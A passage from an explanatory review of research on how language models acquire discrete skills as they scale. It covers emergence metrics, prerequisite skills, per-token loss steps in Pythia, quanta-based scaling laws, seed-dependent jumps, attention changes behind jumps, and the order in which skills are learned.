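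Okawa and colleagues scored each image by multiplying the probabilities that its shape, colour and size were right. This score jumped, while an additive score for the same images improved smoothly, so the choice of metric accounts for part of the jump. Exact match has the same effect because it multiplies probabilities across tokens. The separate scores show that the model also learned to change colour much later than shape or size. This kept the multiplied score low until the end.

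They also worked out a simple case. If a model has probability p of acquiring each missing ability at each step, the chance that it has all n abilities after t steps is

(1 − (1−p)^t)^n

With p = 0.05, the chance of having one particular ability rises from 10% to 90% between about steps 2 and 45. The chance of having all 100 abilities makes the same rise between about steps 74 and 134. The second rise takes more steps, but it looks far more abrupt on a logarithmic axis because the step count less than doubles, compared with a more than twentyfold increase during the first rise.

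The formula assumes that a model that has the parts can combine them. In another experiment, one attribute value appeared only on small triangles in the training data. When asked for that value on a circle, the model still drew small triangles, and further training on the missing combinations did not fix this. Okawa and colleagues caution against applying their results directly to large models.

### Skills with prerequisites

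The subtasks in multitask sparse parity were independent, so a network never needed one skill to learn another. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) used subtasks that combine. In each of four basic subtasks, the network had to compute the parity of four bits in a 64-bit string. In a composite task, it had to compute the parity of all 16 bits used in the basic subtasks. All five tasks were equally frequent in training, so frequency could not explain why the networks learned the basic ones first.

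Of 40 networks trained on all five tasks, 27 learned the composite within 2 billion samples, most of them within 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained only on the composite did, even though all their samples were composite, rather than one in five. The basic tasks probably help by dividing the search into smaller ones. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits from 64, but only about 635,000 to choose four. Once a network has computed the four small parities, it only needs to combine those four values. Networks with a second hidden layer, which could do this in stages, learned the composite faster and slightly more often than networks with one. But the basic tasks also helped single-layer networks, so reuse by a later layer can't be the whole explanation.

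This complicates forecasts based on how often a skill is used, because a skill may be common enough to learn and still not appear if the training data lacks its prerequisites. But Michaud and colleagues called their task "fairly contrived" and noted that developers can train narrow systems, such as self-driving cars, without a broad collection of text.

A later theory, presented in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026), combines frequency and prerequisites in one rule. It estimates that the time to learn a skill is proportional to κ/p, where p is how often the skill is used and κ is how difficult it is given what the network already knows. Learning a prerequisite lowers a skill's κ, but a skill that is used often enough can be learned before its prerequisite. In experiments on a hierarchy of parity tasks, networks learned the simpler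 "parent" tasks first when the tasks built on them were only 1.1 times as frequent. When the dependent tasks were five times as frequent, the networks learned most of them before the parents, apparently directly. Whether a task has a prerequisite can therefore depend on the mix of training data.

The way skills combine also affects the shape of the loss curve. Partial knowledge doesn't help with a single parity, but it does help with a task in which Minniti and colleagues combined two parities using a rule that gives "false" only when both are true. A network that has learned only one of the parities can determine the answer half the time and can do no better than chance otherwise, so its average loss is 0.35 nats. On one of their composite tasks, the loss paused near this level after the network learned the first part, then dropped to near zero when it learned the second. A composite skill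 can arrive in several steps, and a test that records only complete success would show just the last one.

The power law can still hold with this added structure. When Minniti and colleagues made the frequencies in the hierarchy follow a power law, the measured exponents for network size were within 6% of the prediction. The exponents for data were off by 10% to 27% and depended on which part of the curve they fitted. They also trained a small transformer to write numbers as words, and it tended to learn less frequent components later. Both tasks have a compact structure that they knew in advance, and they leave open whether complex skills in natural language develop in such discrete units.

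## Evidence from trained language models

Ordinary text isn't labeled with the skills needed to predict it, so Michaud and colleagues looked for steps in the loss on individual tokens. They used seven sizes of Pythia, a family of models that the research group EleutherAI trained on the same roughly 300 billion tokens and released for study. The models ranged from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the tables that turn tokens into numbers. Each model predicted about 10 million tokens of text it had not trained on.

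### Steps in individual predictions

On some tokens, the loss stayed high up to one model size and was low from the next size on. More typically, it improved at several sizes. Losses near zero were the most common and became more common as the models grew, but the rest were widely spread. If predicting each token depended on a single quantum, the losses would instead have split into a high group and a low group. Tokens with losses of roughly 3.5 to 7 nats contributed most of the average loss.

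Michaud and colleagues borrowed two terms from genetics, calling a token monogenic if it depends on one quantum and polygenic if it depends on several. After "The capital of France is", for example, it helps to know that a name is likely, that the name should be a city, and that the city is Paris. If models learn these at three different sizes, their predictions of that token will improve three times as size increases. On this reading, most tokens are polygenic, and the abrupt drops in loss come from the few monogenic ones.

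This reading can fit almost any result. Seven model sizes have only six gaps between them, and any falling curve can be described as one or more quanta arriving in each gap. Likewise, a gradual rise in a benchmark score can be explained by quanta that are far apart in the learning order, and a jump by quanta that are close together. A real test would require identifying the quanta behind a token without looking at its loss curve, and then predicting the curve. Michaud and colleagues acknowledged that their two categories assume discrete quanta, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise, since they had only one training run at each size.

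"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" made a first attempt to find quanta independently, using a clustering method that it also tested on the parity tasks. The method sorted tokens into 400 groups, using 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, with a loss below 0.1 nats. Many groups looked like recognizable skills, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. In most groups, the model predicted the same token each time, though usually for a coherent reason.

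If group size reflects how often a skill is used, a plot of size against rank on logarithmic axes should have a slope of about −1.08, given the measured parameter exponent of 0.083. The measured slope was −1.24, but Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. The agreement is weak evidence because an uncertainty of 0.2 allows slopes from −1.04 to −1.44, or values of a from 0.04 to 0.44. Across that range, doubling the number of quanta would cut the excess loss by 3% to 26%. The method also puts each token in a single group, although most tokens appeared to depend on several quanta. It used only tokens that a 19-million-parameter model already predicts well, so it can't detect the rarer skills that only larger models learn.

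### Exponents and a joint law

Scaling exponents can be used to test the theory without finding any quanta. The theory predicts a data exponent of a/(a+1), which is always smaller than the parameter exponent a. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind DeepMind's Chinchilla model, provides the best-known measurements. *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) later refitted those results.

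| Fit | Parameter exponent | Predicted data exponent | Measured data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

The original Chinchilla fit was close to the prediction, but the refit is not. The refit's two exponents are nearly equal, which is closer to the Domino model. Because two fits to the same experiments disagree, they give little support to either model. The Kaplan exponents are hard to compare with the others because the Kaplan formula has no floor, which makes its exponents smaller.

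In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a more demanding prediction, about how parameters and data act together. They trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on many passes through 100, 200, 300 or 400 million unique tokens. They tuned the training settings separately for each of the 20 combinations of model size and dataset size.

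The Chinchilla formula adds a term for parameters to a separate term for data. It therefore implies that going from 100 to 400 million tokens lowers the loss by the same amount at every model size. In the experiments, the larger models gained more. This is what the quantization model would lead one to expect, because a small network has no room for the extra skills that more text could teach it. The corresponding formula, where U is the number of different tokens, is

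L(N,U) = E + (A/N + B/U^(1/(1+a)))^a

E is the floor, A and B are constants, and the part in brackets is the inverse of the number of quanta learned. The formula has both predicted exponents built in, one for the case of unlimited text and the other for unlimited parameters. Xu and colleagues also proposed a variant called SoftQ, with one more constant, ρ:

L(N,U) = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+a)))^(a/ρ)

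Setting ρ to 1 recovers the first formula. A very large ρ approaches the 2023 assumption that the scarcer resource alone determines how many quanta a network learns. Xu and colleagues compared both formulas with the Chinchilla formula and an earlier law for repeated data. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error of each in nats.

| Law | Fitted constants | All 20 combinations | Predicting the 400-million-token runs from the rest | Another group's experiments |
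|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Earlier law for repeated data | 7 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Quanta | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The plain quanta formula had about half the error of the Chinchilla formula on the 20 combinations, despite using one fewer constant, and SoftQ did better still on runs that were not used in the fit. This is the best result so far for the theory's claim that parameters and data both limit a single quantity, the number of skills learned. It doesn't show whether the skills arrive suddenly, since gradual learning can give the same exponents. The fitted curve also has a floor of only 0.306 nats, while the measured losses with 100 million tokens were between 3.3 and 3.6. The fit therefore extrapolates a long way, and a different floor would change the exponents. The models and datasets were also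 small by current standards.

### Jumps that depend on the random seed

The abrupt loss curves for individual tokens in Pythia came from one training run per model size, so chance could have produced some of them. In a 2026 essay, *On neural scaling and the quanta hypothesis*, Michaud found that many of the apparent jumps are more gradual in runs with other random seeds.

The average loss across runs can fall gradually with model size even if each run either learns a skill fully or doesn't learn it at all. Suppose a skill cuts the loss on some token from 3 nats to 1. If 30% of runs learn it at one model size and 60% at the next, the average loss falls from 2.4 to 1.8, although each run is at either 3 or 1. To distinguish this from gradual improvement within runs, researchers need enough runs at each size to see the distribution of losses.

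Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small transformers at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. None of the smallest models could add the longer numbers. Highly successful runs first appeared at three layers in one series of models, and at two attention heads per layer in another. At many of the larger sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one of failures and one of successes. The share of runs that scored above 20% rose gradually with size, as did the average score of those runs. But the most common score jumped, at a size well above the one where success first became possible. Someone who trained one model per size would probably have seen that jump and overestimated the size needed for success.

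The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on the worst token of each answer, a continuous measure with no threshold for success. A larger model can also be less likely to succeed. In a counting task with 250 runs per size, success became rarer over a range of widths before becoming common again, even though the successful runs kept improving. The average score fell and then recovered, so a researcher who trained only one model at each size could easily have concluded that larger models were losing the skill.

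Training hundreds of large models from scratch would be far too expensive, so for a more realistic test they started from Qwen2.5-0.5B, an already trained model with half a billion parameters. They made 80 copies, gave each one new random weights in its last attention layer and output layer, and trained it on a mixture of news text and questions from the MMLU exam. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored near zero. At 10%, one cluster still scored near zero, while another scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. When the share of exam questions was above 20%, all 80 copies scored around 25% or higher. A model three times larger did so with only 10% exam questions.

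The two clusters at 10% also appeared in the loss on the exam questions, where a statistical test rejected a single cluster (p < 0.001). But the loss on the training text formed one smooth cluster, so copies that differed completely on the exam were hard to tell apart by this loss. The 80 copies were not independent models, because they shared most of their original training. The clusters differed mainly in whether a copy answered with a valid letter at all.

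These experiments suggest a looser version of the quantization model's second conjecture, in which training a larger model is usually more likely to produce a given skill. A forecast of the size at which a skill appears should then give a probability for each size in a range.

### What changes inside the model

If a jump is real, something in the network should change when it happens. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for that change in Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. Their four simple tasks included finishing a string that had already appeared in full and continuing a numbered list, a skill that Michaud and colleagues had found among their clusters. For each task, they tracked the probability of the correct next token in one chosen prompt.

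Some of the smaller models never learned to finish the repeated string, but all ten runs did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Runs of the same size learned it at very different times, and larger models learned it earlier on average. In the individual runs plotted, the probability stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints (saved copies of the model). Checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart for most of the 143,000 steps of training. Because this measure is a probability, the metric argument doesn't explain the jump.

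Baherwani and colleagues then tested whether a change in attention was responsible for the jump. An attention pattern records how much a head draws on each earlier token. They ran the prompt through the checkpoint after the jump and recorded its patterns. They then made selected heads in the checkpoint before the jump use those patterns, leaving that checkpoint's weights unchanged. Doing this with 16 heads recovered most of the gain. One of these heads had begun to attend to the previous token and another to the earlier copy of the string, much like the two heads of an induction circuit.

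This is stronger evidence than a change that only coincides with the jump. It shows that the earlier checkpoint already had most of what it needed to use the information, but couldn't attend to the right positions. It doesn't show that the attention patterns formed from nothing in 1,000 steps. Baherwani and colleagues also picked the 16 heads that helped most on the prompt they were testing, which favoured a large effect.

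Comparing several copying prompts complicates the idea of a quantum. The same model learned to complete different prompts at different times. In the 410-million-parameter models, pairs of prompts shared on average about 6 of their 16 most important heads, far more than expected by chance. Copying may therefore be a family of overlapping skills, each with its own jump. The number of quanta in copying would then depend on how finely one divides it.

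Baherwani and colleagues also trained transformers on artificial tasks where they knew the correct attention pattern. In one, each cell in a row of coloured cells depended on three neighbouring cells in the row before. With 512 cells per row, the models made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers nudged attention towards the right cells, the initial plateau shrank to about 100 steps. The rule was no harder in a longer row, but the relevant cells were harder to find. How often such a skill is used can't by itself predict when the skill will appear, which supports including difficulty too, as Minniti and colleagues did. Whether attention is also the bottleneck for more advanced skills, or in models above a billion parameters, remains open.

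### The order in which skills appear

If networks learn skills in order of usefulness, different models trained on similar text should learn them in a similar order. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this on 91 tasks, using saved checkpoints of models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Fifty-three were simple tasks, such as putting a word into capitals or translating it, and 38 were composite tasks that chained such operations, for example turning "run" into "RUNNING". The researchers counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed a fixed threshold.

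With the threshold at 80%, the rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, where 1 would mean identical orders. Copying and simple pronoun questions came early, followed by changes of letter case, word forms, and translation, in that order. Liu and colleagues describe nine models in their text, but the average covers 45 pairs, which requires ten. Their table of correlations includes an additional Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters.

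The agreement depends heavily on the fixed threshold. When Liu and colleagues instead counted a task as learned once a model reached half of its own best score, the average correlation was 0.53, and for one pair of models it was only 0.09. They suggest that a weak model can reach half of a poor best score early without being able to do the task. That is a fair objection to relative thresholds, but it also means that the shared order is the order in which tasks become reliably solvable, which may differ from the order in which models start learning them. Tasks that a model never solved were tied for last place, so two models could also agree by failing at the same tasks.

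In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task passed the threshold no earlier than either of its parts, as expected. In the other 22 (29%), 19 composites passed before one of their parts and 3 passed before both, and those 3 all involved picking out a first letter. Each model had only about 20 checkpoints, so many tasks must have passed the threshold at the same checkpoint, and these ties counted as following the expected order.

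Exact-match scoring would produce some of this order even if combining skills required no extra learning. If a model gets each of two operations right 85% of the time, and its errors on them are independent, it gets both right about 72% of the time. It passes the 80% threshold on each operation but not on the composite. The late arrival of composites is therefore weak evidence that models learn parts first and then have to learn how to combine them.

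Another result suggests that combining skills does add a difficulty of its own. Liu and colleagues represented each task by the model's internal activity while solving it, and estimated a composite task's learning curve from the curves of tasks with similar activity. Using all the other tasks, they accounted for 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. When they used only simple tasks, the typical error grew by 0.135 on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1. Composite tasks thus seem to share something in their development that their parts don't capture. The method can't yet predict a new ability before it appears, because it uses internal activity only from prompts the model answers correctly.

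These chained operations are a narrow test of Arora and Goyal's prediction that competence on combinations of skills grows with scale. An earlier evaluation, *Skill-Mix* (Yu and colleagues, 2023), came closer to what they had in mind. In it, a model must write a short text that combines k randomly chosen skills. Because Skill-Mix tests finished models, it can show that a model combines skills, but not whether the ability appeared suddenly or how far it lagged behind the separate skills.

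### The weak quanta hypothesis

In the 2026 essay, Michaud considered a more modest claim, the "weak quanta hypothesis", that only some of what models learn is discrete. Copying a string and answering with a valid letter are plausible examples of discrete skills. Under this hypothesis, explaining why the loss on some tokens declines gradually would no longer require a long list of hidden quanta.

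The weaker claim also explains less, because if much of the loss falls gradually, the scaling law no longer has to be a sum of small jumps, and the use frequencies of the discrete skills need not match its exponent. Michaud did not rule out the full hypothesis, but conceded that no clean experiment could yet refute it. Until someone can identify and count quanta independently of the loss, any smooth curve can be attributed to many small quanta.
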